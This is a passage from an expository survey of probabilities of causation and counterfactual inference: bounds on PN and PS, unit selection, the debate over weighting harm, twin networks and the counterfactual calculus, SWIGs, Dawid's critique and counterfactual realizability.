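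Monotonicity, the assumption that the cause never prevents the effect, narrows the range to a single value. If the drug never saves anyone, the people counted in k are all among the users who died, so the lower bound is the exact value of PN. Monotonicity also implies something we can test, that the death rate when people choose for themselves lies between the trial's two rates. Here it does, since 15 per 1,000 is between 14 and 16. A rate outside that range would refute monotonicity, but passing the test does not prove it.

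The same data bear on a decision by Mr. B, who survived without the drug and now wonders whether to start taking it. His risk is PS, which is between 0.2% and 3.1% based on these data, or 0.2% if the drug never prevents a death. The death rates among users (0.2%) and in the trial's drug group (1.6%) do not measure his risk, because they are not specific to people who avoided the drug and survived. Using a counterfactual as a forecast in this way assumes that his susceptibility has not changed. Tian and Pearl note that a trial giving the drug to people who have so far avoided it would be a more direct method.

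### More likely than not

To meet the civil standard, PN has to be above 0.5. Courts have often applied a simpler test, which is whether the exposure more than doubles the risk. The relative risk, RR, is P(Y = 1 | X = 1) / P(Y = 1 | X = 0). If there is no confounding, so that exposed people would have had the same risk as the unexposed had they not been exposed, the lower bound becomes

PN ≥ 1 − 1/RR.

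Suppose 25 of every 1,000 exposed workers fall ill, compared with 10 of every 1,000 unexposed workers. At most 10 of the 25 would have fallen ill anyway, so the exposure was necessary in at least 15 of the 25 cases, or 60%. This minimum share is above one half whenever the relative risk is above 2.

A relative risk below 2 does not show that PN is below one half. If only 15 exposed workers per 1,000 fall ill, the lower bound on PN is one third. But the exposure might have protected the 10 who would otherwise have fallen ill, in which case it caused all 15 illnesses. PN could therefore be anywhere from one third to 1. A court that rejects the claim because the risk did not double is assuming monotonicity, that the exposure never prevents the illness, perhaps without realizing it. This assumption is often reasonable for a poison and less so for a drug.

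Confounding can make even a tripled risk worthless as evidence. Suppose half of a workforce is exposed, and 30% of the exposed workers fall ill, compared with 10% of the others. The formula gives a PN of at least two thirds. But if the exposed workers also smoke more, perhaps 30% of them would have fallen ill without the exposure. Then 20% of the whole workforce would be ill if nobody were exposed, which is also the actual rate, so the lower bound is 0. Tian and Pearl express this as a correction to 1 − 1/RR:

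[P(Y = 1 | X = 0) − P(Y_{X=0} = 1)] / P(X = 1, Y = 1).

For the workers, the correction is (0.10 − 0.20)/0.15, or minus two thirds, which cancels the apparent effect. In Mr. A's case, the correction helps the plaintiff. The records alone give 1 − 14 = −13, and the correction adds 14, bringing the total to 1.

The correction for Mr. A is so large because it is divided by the tiny share of people who took the drug and died, which also magnifies any error in the data. If 15 patients per 1,000 had died in the control group instead of 14, the lower bound would have fallen from 1 to 0. A rate of 13 would have been impossible, because non-users who died already make up 14 per 1,000 of the population. The civil standard would be met only if the true rate were below 14.5. In a control group of 1,000 patients, chance typically shifts the number of deaths by three or four. Measuring the rate to within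 half a death per 1,000 would take a control group of roughly 200,000. Tian and Pearl say they contrived the figures and that their conclusion ignores sampling error. *General sample size analysis for probabilities of causation* (2026) observes that most work on such bounds assumes large enough samples, and gives a way to calculate how many people a study needs for a chosen margin of error.

A larger sample would not help if the trial and the records cover different kinds of people. Mueller and Pearl (2022) acknowledge in *Personalized Decision Making* that trials recruit patients by strict health criteria and that taking part can affect how patients respond. If Mr. A's trial left out a few of the sickest patients, the population's death rate without the drug could be 15 per 1,000 rather than 14, and the data would no longer support the case against the manufacturer.

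### Choosing whom to treat

The same probabilities can help to decide whom to treat. In 2019 Ang Li and Pearl introduced the unit selection problem, which is to find the people for whom an action is most worthwhile. Their example, as *An Algorithm and Complexity Results for Causal Unit Selection* (2023) describes it, is a company that wants to encourage customers to renew a subscription. Suppose a renewal costs $100 and the company can offer a $20 discount:

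| Type of customer | Renews with the offer | Renews without it | Gain from making the offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complier | Yes | No | $80 |
| Always-taker | Yes | Yes | −$20 |
| Never-taker | No | No | $0 |
| Defier | No | Yes | −$100 |

The company cannot tell which type a given customer is, but it can calculate the average gain for customers with particular characteristics by multiplying each type's gain by its share of those customers and adding the results. Li and Pearl derived bounds on this average from trial data and records.

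With these gains the company doesn't need to know the shares, because the average gain is the difference in revenue between customers who get the offer and customers who don't, which an ordinary randomized test measures. *Unit Selection* (2022) gives two conditions under which the average has a single value. One is monotonicity, and the other is "gain equality", which means that the gains for compliers and defiers have the same sum as those for always-takers and never-takers. Here both sums are −$20. Gain equality fails if the company counts an extra $50 loss for driving away a customer who would have stayed, since that loss depends on how she would respond both with and without the offer.

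In medicine, the disputed question is whether to count an extra loss for patients whom a treatment kills. Mueller and Pearl imagine a trial in which 49% of patients survive with a drug and 21% without it, with the same results for men and women. Outside the trial, 70% of each sex choose the drug. Among women, 27% of those who choose it survive, compared with 70% of those who avoid it. Among men, the figure is 70% for both groups. The surviving men already account for everyone who could survive in each arm of the trial, so for every 100 men we can fill in the whole table:

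| | 70 men who choose the drug | 30 men who avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Would survive with the drug | 49 | 0 |
| Would survive without it | 0 | 21 |

The drug would save 49 of the 100 men and kill 21. By the same calculation, it would save about 28 of 100 women and kill none. Mueller and Pearl conclude that a woman should take the drug without hesitation, while a man faces a difficult decision.

Dawid and Stephen Senn call this approach "dangerously misguided" in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* (2023). They defend the standard rule, which is to treat if patients do better on average with treatment than without. The rival rule is to treat only if

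P(benefit) > (1 + λ) P(harm),

where benefit means that the treatment saves the patient, harm means that it kills her, and λ is the extra weight we give to harm. If λ is 0, this is the standard rule. If λ is 2, the men should not get the drug, because 0.49 is less than 3 × 0.21. But then only 21 of every 100 men survive, when 49 would have survived with treatment. *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023) warns that policies of this kind will in general lead to more deaths.

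*Quantifying Harm* (2022) presents the rule as a generalization of the standard one and says the extra weight reflects the medical principle "first do no harm". Mueller and Pearl defend the distinction with the example of a drug that relieves pain and leaves the death rate at 10%. They expect everyone to accept the drug if it affects nobody's survival, but they expect people without urgent pain to refuse it if it saves 10% of patients and kills another 10%. But a patient's own risk of death is 10% in both cases, with or without the drug. To refuse, she has to think that being killed by a drug is worse than dying of her disease. Many people may feel that way, but a doctor cannot learn from the data how much weight to give that feeling.

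Another criticism is that the men at risk can be identified without counterfactuals. Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, regard a patient's preference as an ordinary characteristic, like age. Taking the drug lowers survival from 70% to 0 among men who would avoid it and raises survival from 0 to 70% among men who would choose it. Treating only the second group would let 70 of every 100 men survive, the figure Mueller and Pearl hoped to reach by finding a biological marker for the men at risk. Sarvet and Stensrud also prove that a trial and records from the same population can show that a treatment kills somebody only if the same data show that it raises the death rate among patients who would choose it or among those who would avoid it.

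This seems right about detecting harm, and it removes much of the apparent advantage of the counterfactual analysis. But the theorem does not give the amount of harm, which someone with a positive λ still needs. The example also depends on men being extraordinarily good at avoiding whichever option would certainly kill them. If a real trial and survey gave these figures, a more likely explanation would be that the trial had recruited sicker patients.

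The critics add that the probability of harm is usually uncertain, so doctors often couldn't apply the rule. Watson and Beckers (2026), in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, reply that an upper bound on this probability can be enough. Since P(benefit) − P(harm) equals the average effect, the rule amounts to treating whenever P(harm) is less than the average effect divided by λ, which must hold if the upper bound is below that threshold. They show that in one of Dawid and Senn's examples the ordinary bounds justify treatment when λ = 2.

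### Narrower bounds

The ordinary bounds are often too wide to decide anything, so researchers look for further information, such as a characteristic that predicts how people respond. Suppose half of all patients recover with a treatment and half recover without it, so that it might benefit anywhere from none of them to half. Now suppose half of the patients carry a certain gene, and 90% of these carriers recover with treatment and 10% without it, while the figures are reversed for the other patients. At least 80% of the carriers must benefit, so at least 40% of all patients do, and the range narrows to between 40% and 50%.

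*General Probabilities of Causation with Causal Knowledge* (2026) extends this kind of reasoning to treatments and outcomes with more than two values. It also covers mediators, the variables that carry the treatment's effect to the outcome. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) develops an approach for researchers who know only part of the causal graph. They add what they know as constraints on the possible shares of each patient type.

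Without such knowledge, researchers still had to find sharp (best possible) bounds for variables with many values. Earlier work had produced valid formulas but had not shown that they were sharp in every case. In *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation*, Shu and Li (2026) prove that they are and show that a single formula covers all discrete cases. *Probabilities of Causation for Continuous Outcomes* (2026) tightens the bounds for continuous outcomes, such as blood pressure, without assuming monotonicity.

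Watson and Beckers narrow the bounds with an assumption weaker than monotonicity. As in Beckers's earlier work, recovery can be partly random even with the background fixed, and a patient's outcomes with and without treatment are then independent. Their assumption, "stochastic monotonicity", requires only that treatment never lowers anyone's chance of recovery. It holds if treatment raises a patient's chance from 0.4 to 0.6, even though the probability that she would recover without treatment but not with it is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. Ordinary monotonicity rules out that combination of outcomes.

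They apply the assumption to a trial with the same recovery rates as before, 49% and 21%, but with less extreme records. With λ = 2, the probability of harm has to be below 0.28/2 = 0.14:

| Information used | Probability of harm | Treat? |
|---|---|---|
| Trial only | 0 to 0.21 | Undecided |
| Trial and records | 0 to 0.16 | Undecided |
| Trial, records and stochastic monotonicity | 0 to 0.115 | Yes |
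| Trial, records and monotonicity | 0 | Yes |

This definition probably counts too much as harm. A useless treatment that leaves every patient with a 50% chance of recovery would "harm" a quarter of them purely through luck. Watson and Beckers note that people chose λ = 2 with deterministic responses in mind and that a lower value may suit models with this kind of randomness.

They also consider a stronger assumption, that no background factor makes treatment or recovery nearly certain or nearly impossible. In a test on data about education and income, this assumption reduced the width of the range for PN from 0.344 to 0.069. But that result used the true minimum distance from certainty, which they could calculate because they had built the test model. In a real study, the data can rule out some values for this distance but cannot confirm the right one, and a researcher who sets it too high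 may get a narrow range that doesn't contain the true PN.

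## Graphs that represent several worlds at once

In the drug example, we combined a trial with records to find that about 60% of the treated patients would have survived without the drug. The same subtraction gives the survival rate that untreated patients would have had with it. If everyone took the drug, 25% of patients would survive, and those who actually took it and survived make up 21.5% of the population. The other 3.5% must come from the 71% who went untreated, so

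P(Y_{X=1} = 1 | X = 0) = (0.25 − 0.215) / 0.71 = 0.049.

In fact, 32% of the untreated patients survived, so the drug would have lowered their survival rate by about 27 percentage points. Researchers call this difference the effect of treatment on the untreated. They can also measure it directly by recording each patient's choice before randomizing. We discuss this design, called counterfactual randomization, in the next section.

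Shpitser and Pearl (2012, first presented in 2007) note in *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested* that this calculation works for any causal graph if the treatment has only two values. It fails with three, such as no drug, a low dose and a high dose. We can still start from the survival rate if everyone took the high dose and subtract the share of patients who actually took it and survived. But the remainder now combines patients who took nothing with patients who took the low dose, and we don't know how to divide it between them.

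We can use the causal graph to separate the groups, or to do without a trial. A missing arrow means that one variable does not directly affect another, whatever the functions are. The missing arrows alone imply some independences between variables, including some between variables in different worlds.

### The twin network

Pearl and his colleagues developed a test for finding these independences in the 1980s, called d-separation. To find out whether two variables are independent given a set of other variables, we examine every path between them, ignoring the direction of the arrows. The set blocks a path if either of these conditions holds somewhere along it:

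- The path contains a chain, A → B → C, or a fork, A ← B → C, and B is in the set.
- The path contains a collider, A → B ← C, and neither B nor any of its descendants is in the set.

Colliders work the opposite way from chains and forks because learning about a common effect makes its causes dependent. Two dice rolls are independent, but if we know their sum, either one determines the other. If a set of variables blocks every path between two other variables, it d-separates them, and they are independent given the set in every model with that graph.

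To use this test for counterfactuals, we need a graph that contains variables from both worlds. Balke and Pearl's twin network is such a graph. The drug model has three endogenous variables, which are hypertension (Z), treatment (X) and survival (Y). We draw the graph once for the actual world and once for the world in which someone sets X to x. In the second copy, we delete the arrows into X. We then connect both copies to the same exogenous variables:

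| Actual world | Parents | Imagined world | Parents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z | U_r, U_z | Z_x | U_r, U_z |
| X | Z, U_x | x | None |
| Y | X, U_r, U_y | Y_x | x, U_r, U_y |

In the twin network, Z d-separates X from Y_x, so X and Y_x are independent given Z. This means that once we know whether a patient has hypertension, the doctor's decision to treat her carries no further information about how she would do on the drug. Every path between X and Y_x leaves X through Z or through Y. Paths that begin with X ← Z, such as X ← Z ← U_r → Y_x, are blocked because Z is the middle of a chain or fork and we condition on it. Paths that begin with X → Y, such as X → Y ← U_r → Y_x, are blocked because Y is a collider that we don't condition on.

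If we also learn whether the patient survived, the paths through Y open. This makes it harder to find the chance that an untreated patient who *died* would have survived with the drug. In the full model, that chance was 0.0217.

If we know the functions as well as the graph, we can calculate counterfactual probabilities in the twin network with the standard methods for Bayesian networks. The amount of computation depends heavily on the treewidth, a measure of how densely connected a graph is. According to *On the Complexity of Counterfactual Reasoning* (2022), a network that represents N worlds has a treewidth of at most N(w + 1) − 1, where w is the treewidth of the original network. For a twin network, the bound is 2w + 1.

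### Duplicated variables

We can miss independences in a twin network because it may contain the same variable twice. *Counterfactual Reasoning* (Ferreira, 2026) gives an example in which a hidden factor affects both the treatment X and a recorded variable C, and C affects the outcome Y. Suppose C is a patient's diet and the hidden factor is her income. X is independent of Y_x given C, but we can miss this if the network has a separate copy of C for each world, because conditioning on one copy doesn't block the path through the other.

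The twin network contains the path X ← income → C_x → Y_x, where C_x is her diet in the imagined world. C is not on this path, so conditioning on C doesn't block it, and X and Y_x appear to be dependent given C. But the treatment has no effect on diet, so C_x always equals C. Conditioning on C therefore also fixes C_x, and X and Y_x are independent given C.

Correa and Bareinboim (2024), in *Counterfactual Graphical Models*, avoid this problem with a graph they call an ancestral multi-world network. It can represent any number of worlds, and we build it in three steps:

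1. Remove from each variable's subscript any intervention that cannot affect it. This turns C_x into C.
2. Draw only the variables in the question and their ancestors, each in its own world.
3. Add a shared background variable wherever two versions of the same variable remain, and wherever two variables have a hidden common cause.

For the question about diet, the only path left is X ← income → C → Y_x, which conditioning on C blocks. Correa and Bareinboim prove that d-separation in this network finds every independence the causal graph guarantees, so if it fails to separate two variables, they are dependent in some models with the same graph. The test's running time grows in proportion to the number of worlds and the size of the graph.

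### The counterfactual calculus

Correa and Bareinboim combine the network with three rules for rewriting counterfactual probabilities:

1. *Consistency.* This is the earlier consistency rule, extended to any world: P(Y_{tx} = y, X_t = x) = P(Y_t = y, X_t = x), where t stands for any other interventions.
2. *Independence.* We can add or remove X_t as evidence about Y_r if the remaining evidence d-separates them in the ancestral multi-world network.
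3. *Exclusion.* We can change Y_{xz} to Y_z if X has no directed path to Y after we delete the arrows into Z.

With these rules, we can calculate the survival rate of untreated patients from the records alone. The query is P(Y_{X=1} = 1 | X = 0). First, we split it by hypertension status, using ordinary probability:

Σ_z P(Y_{X=1} = 1 | Z = z, X = 0) P(Z = z | X = 0).

Treatment and Y_{X=1} are independent given hypertension, so Rule 2 lets us remove X = 0 from the first factor and add X = 1:

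Σ_z P(Y_{X=1} = 1 | Z = z, X = 1) P(Z = z | X = 0).

The first factor now describes patients who actually took the drug, so by Rule 1 we can replace Y_{X=1} with Y:

Σ_z P(Y = 1 | Z = z, X = 1) P(Z = z | X = 0).

Every term is now a proportion in the records. Among untreated patients, 3.3% have hypertension. The survival rates with the drug are still 100% for patients with hypertension and 1.64% for those without it. The result is 0.033 × 1 + 0.967 × 0.0164 = 0.049, the same as before.

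This derivation doesn't need Rule 3. Correa and Bareinboim derive the same formula for a graph in which a patient's age affects both her treatment and her survival, and they use Rule 3 there because treatment cannot change her age.

The first calculation requires a trial but no graph. The second can be done without a trial, but it requires that some patients in each hypertension group took the drug, and it would give the wrong answer if doctors had also noticed some unrecorded sign of resistance.

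The do-calculus, Pearl's earlier set of rules for interventions, follows from the new rules. For example, his rule for exchanging an observation for an action combines Rules 2 and 1, as in our derivation.

Correa and Bareinboim prove that the calculus is sound, so every derivation gives a correct formula. They also prove that it is complete, so if the graph and the available data determine a counterfactual probability, these rules and the laws of probability are enough to derive it from the data. When no derivation exists, further assumptions about the functions could still make the probability identifiable. For example, Shpitser and Pearl point out that every counterfactual is identifiable in a linear model.

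### Algorithms for finding the formula

Finding the right sequence of steps in the calculus can be difficult in a large graph. Shpitser and Pearl had already devised algorithms that do this automatically when the results of every possible experiment are available. The first, ID*, handles queries without evidence. It draws a copy of the graph for each world, merges variables that must be equal, and divides the merged graph into groups of variables linked by hidden common causes. Each group contributes one factor to the answer. An experiment can supply that factor unless the group requires a variable that affects it to have two different values, in which case the algorithm reports failure.

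The simplest failure occurs when X affects Y and we ask for the joint probability of Y_{X=0} and Y_{X=1}. Both responses depend on the same background factors, but X would have to be 0 for one and 1 for the other. The same conflict arises when we ask whether an untreated patient who died would have survived with the drug. It doesn't arise when we ask whether untreated patients in general would have survived with the drug, because that query doesn't include their actual outcomes.

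The second algorithm, IDC*, handles queries with evidence. Where d-separation allows, it turns observed values into interventions. It then applies ID* to the query and the remaining evidence together and divides by the probability of the evidence. *Identifying Counterfactual Queries with the R Package cfid* (2022) describes software that runs both algorithms.

One of Shpitser and Pearl's examples shows how a graph can help with several doses. A drug, X, affects a symptom, Y, only through an intermediate variable, W. Hidden factors affect both the dose and the symptom, but W shares no hidden cause with either. If we leave out a second drug that their example also includes, the formula for patients who took dose x′ is

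P(Y_x = y | X = x′) = Σ_w P(Y_w = y | X = x′) P(W_x = w).

Neither factor requires a patient to take two different doses. The first comes from an experiment that sets W and records the dose each patient took on her own, and the second comes from an experiment that sets the dose.

Researchers rarely have the results of every possible experiment. In *Nested Counterfactual Identification from Arbitrary Surrogate Experiments*, Correa, Lee and Bareinboim (2021) give an algorithm that works with any available combination of observational and experimental data. It splits a query into factors, one for each group of variables linked by hidden common causes, and checks whether the data can identify each factor. Some queries that condition on evidence can be answered even when one factor is unidentifiable, because that factor appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels.

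*On Identifiability of Conditional Causal Effects* (2023) disputes a step in their proof that the algorithm finds every identifiable query with evidence. The objection also matters for the calculus, because Correa and Bareinboim use this algorithm to prove that the calculus is complete. It challenges only the claim that no formula exists when the algorithm fails, not the formulas that the algorithm returns. Correa and colleagues have since revised their report, so the objection may not apply to the current proof.

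### Direct and indirect effects

The 2021 algorithm also covers nested counterfactuals, which set a mediator to the value it would have had in another world. Researchers use them to separate direct effects from indirect ones and to define the incentives of AI agents.

Ferreira's example is hepatitis, which can cause death directly or through fibrosis, the scarring of the liver. Let H, F and D stand for hepatitis, fibrosis and death, and let three independent fair coins supply the background factors:

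- H ← U_H
- F ← 1 if H = 1 or U_F = 1, and 0 otherwise
- D ← 1 if U_D = 1 and the patient has hepatitis or fibrosis, and 0 otherwise

We could measure the direct effect of hepatitis by setting fibrosis to the same value for everyone, which gives one *controlled* direct effect for each value of fibrosis. If nobody has fibrosis, hepatitis raises the risk of death from 0 to 1/2. If everyone has fibrosis, the risk is 1/2 with or without hepatitis, so the effect is 0.

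The *natural* direct effect is a single number. We change hepatitis from 0 to 1 but leave each patient's fibrosis as it would have been without hepatitis, F_{H=0}. For the *natural* indirect effect, we leave hepatitis at 0 but give each patient the fibrosis she would have had with it, F_{H=1}. The risks are:

| Hepatitis | Fibrosis | Risk of death |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | F_{H=0} | 1/4 |
| 1 | F_{H=0} | 1/2 |
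| 0 | F_{H=1} | 1/2 |
| 1 | F_{H=1} | 1/2 |

The natural direct effect is the second row minus the first, or 1/4. The natural indirect effect is the third row minus the first, also 1/4. The total effect, the last row minus the first, is 1/4 as well. The direct and indirect effects don't add up to the total because either hepatitis or fibrosis alone is enough to put a patient at risk.

To calculate a nested counterfactual without knowing the functions, we first remove the nesting by listing the values the mediator could have. Correa and colleagues prove that this is always possible. For the second row,

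P(D_{H=1, F_{H=0}} = 1) = Σ_f P(D_{H=1, F=f} = 1, F_{H=0} = f).

The sum still combines two worlds, since hepatitis is 1 in one event and 0 in the other. If the events are independent, we can multiply their separate probabilities:

Σ_f P(D_{H=1, F=f} = 1) P(F_{H=0} = f) = 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/2.

We could estimate the first factor from an experiment that sets both hepatitis and fibrosis, and the second from one that sets only hepatitis. The independence follows from the graph if no hidden factor affects both fibrosis and death.

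### An independence that trials cannot check

The objection to this method is that no standard trial can test the independence between worlds, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without hepatitis. Only some hidden common causes show up in trials.

Suppose a drug affects sleep, which may in turn affect recovery. Half of all patients would sleep well without the drug and half would sleep well with it, and a patient's sleep in one case is unrelated to her sleep in the other. Without the drug, half of them recover however they sleep. There are two possible mechanisms for patients who take the drug:

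- Each patient has a hidden type that determines whether she needs good or poor sleep to recover. The two types are equally common and unrelated to how patients sleep.
- Each patient recovers exactly when she sleeps as she would have slept without the drug.

Every trial gives the same results for both mechanisms. If researchers set both the drug and the quality of sleep, half of the patients recover in every combination. If they set only the drug, half recover, and recovery is unrelated to sleep. But if patients took the drug and slept as they would have without it, half would recover under the first mechanism and all would recover under the second. The natural direct effect is therefore 0 under the first mechanism and 1/2 under the second.

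In the second case, a patient's sleep without the drug depends on a background factor that also affects her recovery with the drug. A trial that gives her the drug cannot reveal this connection, because the factor does not affect her sleep when she takes the drug. The formula for natural effects assumes that no such factor exists.

We make this assumption in a structural causal model when we treat the exogenous variables of different functions as independent. Wang and colleagues observe that statisticians new to causal models often consider it mild, because it resembles the independent errors of ordinary statistical models. It may be justified for a machine whose parts we understand, but it is much harder to defend for sleep and recovery.

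### Single-world intervention graphs

In 2013 Thomas Richardson and James Robins proposed the single-world intervention graph (SWIG), which doesn't require assumptions of this kind. To build one, we split the treatment variable into two halves. The first half, X, is the treatment the patient would naturally receive, and it keeps the incoming arrows. The second half, x, is the value someone sets, and it keeps the outgoing arrows. We then relabel every variable that x can affect as a potential response, so Y becomes Y_x.

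In the SWIG for the drug model, hypertension affects X, x affects Y_x, and resistance affects both hypertension and Y_x. The only path between X and Y_x is X ← Z ← U_r → Y_x, and conditioning on hypertension blocks it. We can therefore derive the 4.9% survival rate for untreated patients without the stronger assumptions.

A single-world intervention graph (SWIG) can contain Y_{X=0} or Y_{X=1}, but not both. From the two graphs, one for each value of X, we can conclude that, given hypertension, treatment is independent of each response separately, but not that it is independent of the pair. *Multivariate Counterfactual Systems And Causal Graphical Models* (2020), by Shpitser, Richardson and Robins, uses SWIGs to restate the do-calculus in terms of potential outcomes. The restated calculus also covers questions about the treatment people would naturally have chosen, which the do notation cannot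 express.

SWIGs can also make ordinary independences easier to see. Wang and colleagues cite an exercise in Pearl's *Causality* with two treatments, A and B. The SWIG shows that B is independent of the outcome under both treatments, given A and another variable, although Pearl claimed that the graph did not imply this.

Without assumptions about several worlds, some quantities are no longer identifiable, including natural direct and indirect effects. Correa and Bareinboim's network covers more questions because it relies on the stronger assumptions of a structural causal model. A researcher who rejects those assumptions can still report the controlled direct effects of hepatitis, which are 1/2 without fibrosis and 0 with it. She could also average them, weighting by how common fibrosis is without hepatitis. But to call that average the natural direct effect, she would have to assume the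 independence between worlds that she rejected.

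## Whether counterfactual claims can be tested

Some statisticians decline to make assumptions about several worlds at once because no ordinary trial can check such assumptions. The British statistician Philip Dawid went further. In *Causal inference without counterfactuals* (2000), he argued that researchers don't need counterfactuals to predict the effects of an action, and that counterfactuals may mislead them.

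### Dawid's argument

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody can observe the same unit under two treatments. A person with a headache either takes an aspirin or doesn't, so we see only one of her two responses.
2. Data can therefore show how headaches turn out with aspirin and how they turn out without it, but not how the two outcomes go together in one person.
3. It follows that two models can disagree about the joint distribution of the responses and still make the same predictions for everything we could observe.
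4. Models that no observation can distinguish should lead to the same conclusions, a principle Dawid calls Jeffreys's Law. Our conclusions should therefore not depend on the joint distribution.

Dawid (2020), in *Causal Inference Isn’t What You Think It Is*, contrasts two ways of summarizing an effect. Suppose that without aspirin half of all headaches last two hours and half last four, while with aspirin half last one hour and half last two. Aspirin shortens headaches by an average of 1.5 hours, however we pair the outcomes. But the average ratio of the duration without aspirin to the duration with it depends on the pairing, which no trial can determine. If the longer headaches without aspirin are also the longer ones with it, every headache is twice as long without aspirin, and the average ratio is 2. If the order reverses, the ratios are 1 and 4, and the average is 2.5.

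Someone deciding whether to take an aspirin can compare the distribution of outcomes if she takes it with the distribution if she doesn't, and choose the one she prefers. She doesn't need to know the joint distribution of the two outcomes. Dawid calls this kind of question "effects of causes" and thinks ordinary statistical decision theory is enough to answer it. He contrasts it with "causes of effects", such as whether the aspirin cured a headache that has gone.

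### Pearl's reply

The journal published Dawid's paper with comments from several scholars. In one of these, *The Logic of Counterfactuals in Causal Inference*, Pearl (2000) compares counterfactuals to physical laws. If a resistor carries 2 amperes at 10 volts, Ohm's law implies that the voltage would have been 15 volts had the current been 3 amperes. We can't pass both currents through the resistor at once, but we can test the law by changing the current and measuring the voltage again.

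A counterfactual claim about a resistor can be tested with a second measurement because the resistance is still the same, whereas a patient's condition may have changed. Pearl suggests following the same people through many headaches, assuming that their characteristics stay the same. He interprets the claim that aspirin cured a headache as a prediction that people whom aspirin has helped before are more likely than average to benefit from it the next time.

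That seems to replace the question with a different one. Suppose 80% of headaches clear up with aspirin and 50% without it, the chances are the same for everyone, and each headache is independent of the others. Repeated trials would show only that past relief doesn't predict later relief. Yet if today's headache cleared up after aspirin, the probability that it would have persisted without aspirin could still be anywhere from 37.5% to 62.5%, depending on how its outcomes with and without aspirin are related.

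Pearl also argues against Dawid that a conclusion with no practical consequences does no harm if it is wrong, and that we can test one with consequences by seeing whether decisions based on it turn out well. But a verdict that a drug killed Mr. A has consequences for the manufacturer, and no later event will show whether he would have lived without the drug.

Pearl's other points are stronger. Dawid's claim that we cannot "assess empirically the validity of any modeling assumption" about counterfactuals is too sweeping, since comparing a trial with records can refute monotonicity, for example. Pearl also defends using unobservable quantities in a derivation, comparing Dawid's restriction to a ban on negative numbers, which nobody can observe in isolation but which help us reach conclusions we can check. Pearl agrees that the final question should be one that evidence can answer, so he and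 Dawid disagree mainly about what language to use when predicting the effects of actions.

### Dawid on the causes of effects

Park and colleagues say that Dawid sees no point in a theory of the causes of effects, because nobody could corroborate it with data. They concede that counterfactuals cannot be validated without assumptions. But Dawid's later position is milder than they suggest. In *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects*, Dawid and Musio (2021) still consider counterfactuals unnecessary for predicting effects, but say that we need them to analyse the causes of a past event. Pearl had challenged Dawid to express the question about the cured headache without counterfactuals, and the two now seem to agree that such questions require them.

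Dawid and Musio add that the answers are partly arbitrary. Knowing more about the structure of the problem can reduce this but generally can't eliminate it. In the interview *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (2023), Dawid says that structural causal models work fine for the effects of causes but leave "too many ambiguities" about the causes of effects. He also says that he doesn't regard the future as determined, especially where his own actions may affect it. This helps explain why he distrusts models that give every patient a fixed response.

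### Recording a choice before randomizing it

*Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, 2015) showed that an experiment can sample from some counterfactual distributions. Until recently, researchers generally assumed that they could sample only from observational and interventional ones. An ordinary randomized trial overrides a person's choice, so we never learn what she would have chosen. But we can first ask her which option she intends to take, record her answer as X, and then flip a coin to assign her an option x. Her outcome is Y_x. Repeating this with many people gives samples from P(Y_x, X), which is counterfactual because the assigned option may differ from the intended one.

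They illustrate this with a casino. Players who follow their inclination win 15% of the time, while players whose machine is random win 30% of the time. We can reproduce these figures with two slot machines, A and B, if the casino detects which machine a player prefers and lowers its payout. Suppose half of the players prefer each machine. The 30% on machine B is then an average over players who prefer B, who win 15% of the time, and players who prefer A. The second group's winning rate must be

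(0.30 − 0.5 × 0.15) / 0.5 = 0.45.

The same calculation for machine A completes the table:

| | Wins on A | Wins on B |
|---|---|---|
| Players who prefer A | 15% | 45% |
| Players who prefer B | 45% | 15% |

Problems like this, in which someone repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs, are called multi-armed bandits. A standard bandit algorithm compares the machines' average payouts, finds no difference, and wins 30% of the time. A player who notices which machine she is inclined to choose and plays the other one wins 45% of the time.

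With two machines, we can find this by subtraction, without asking players what they intended. Subtraction is no longer enough with three machines or three doses of a drug.

The method assumes that players report their intentions correctly and that asking them doesn't affect the result. We can partly check this because, when the coin selects the machine a player said she preferred, she should win 15% of the time, the same rate as players who weren't asked.

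### Which counterfactuals an experiment can reach

Raghavan and Bareinboim (2025), in *Counterfactual Realizability*, work out how far experiments of this kind can go. They call a distribution realizable if some sequence of physical operations would let us draw independent samples from it, whichever model with the given causal graph is the true one. Identifiability, by contrast, means that we can calculate the distribution from other data. They allow four operations:

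- *Select* a new unit at random.
- *Read* the value of a variable.
- *Randomize* a variable, which erases its natural value.
- *Counterfactually randomize* a variable, which sends a random value to some or all of its direct effects but leaves its natural value intact.

They also assume that a unit can go through each mechanism only once. Giving a patient an antidote and starting again would not get around this, since she might have developed a tolerance to the drug. The second attempt would be like testing a different patient.

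Besides recording someone's intention, researchers can randomize counterfactually by changing what a mechanism perceives. One example is an AI system that issues speeding tickets from traffic videos. Auditors want to know whether a car's colour affects the decision directly, or only because people react to a red car in ways that affect its speed. They can edit the video so that a blue car looks red. The car's speed is still what it was when the car was blue, so the system's decision is Y_{red, Z_{blue}}, where Z is whether the car was speeding. The natural direct effect depends on this kind of nested counterfactual.

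A similar experiment would distinguish the two mechanisms in the sleep example, which no ordinary trial can do. Researchers would have to deliver the drug to whatever controls recovery while keeping it away from whatever controls sleep. Editing a video is easy, but there may be no known way to separate a drug's effects like this.

Raghavan and Bareinboim give a simple criterion for which distributions are realizable, meaning that we could sample from them, if we could send a separate value along every arrow in the graph. We list the variables in the query and their ancestors, each with the interventions that affect it. The query's distribution is realizable exactly when no variable is listed with two different sets of interventions.

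Suppose a college uses separate programs to decide on admission, Y, and a scholarship, Z, and let X be the name on an applicant's CV. The college can send the CV to the admission program under the name x and to the scholarship program under the name x', so P(Y_x, Z_{x'}) is realizable. But if a member of staff first scores the CV and both programs use only her score, the college would need to know how she scores the same applicant under each name. Once she has read the CV under one name, she can't read it for the first time under the other, so the distribution is no longer realizable.

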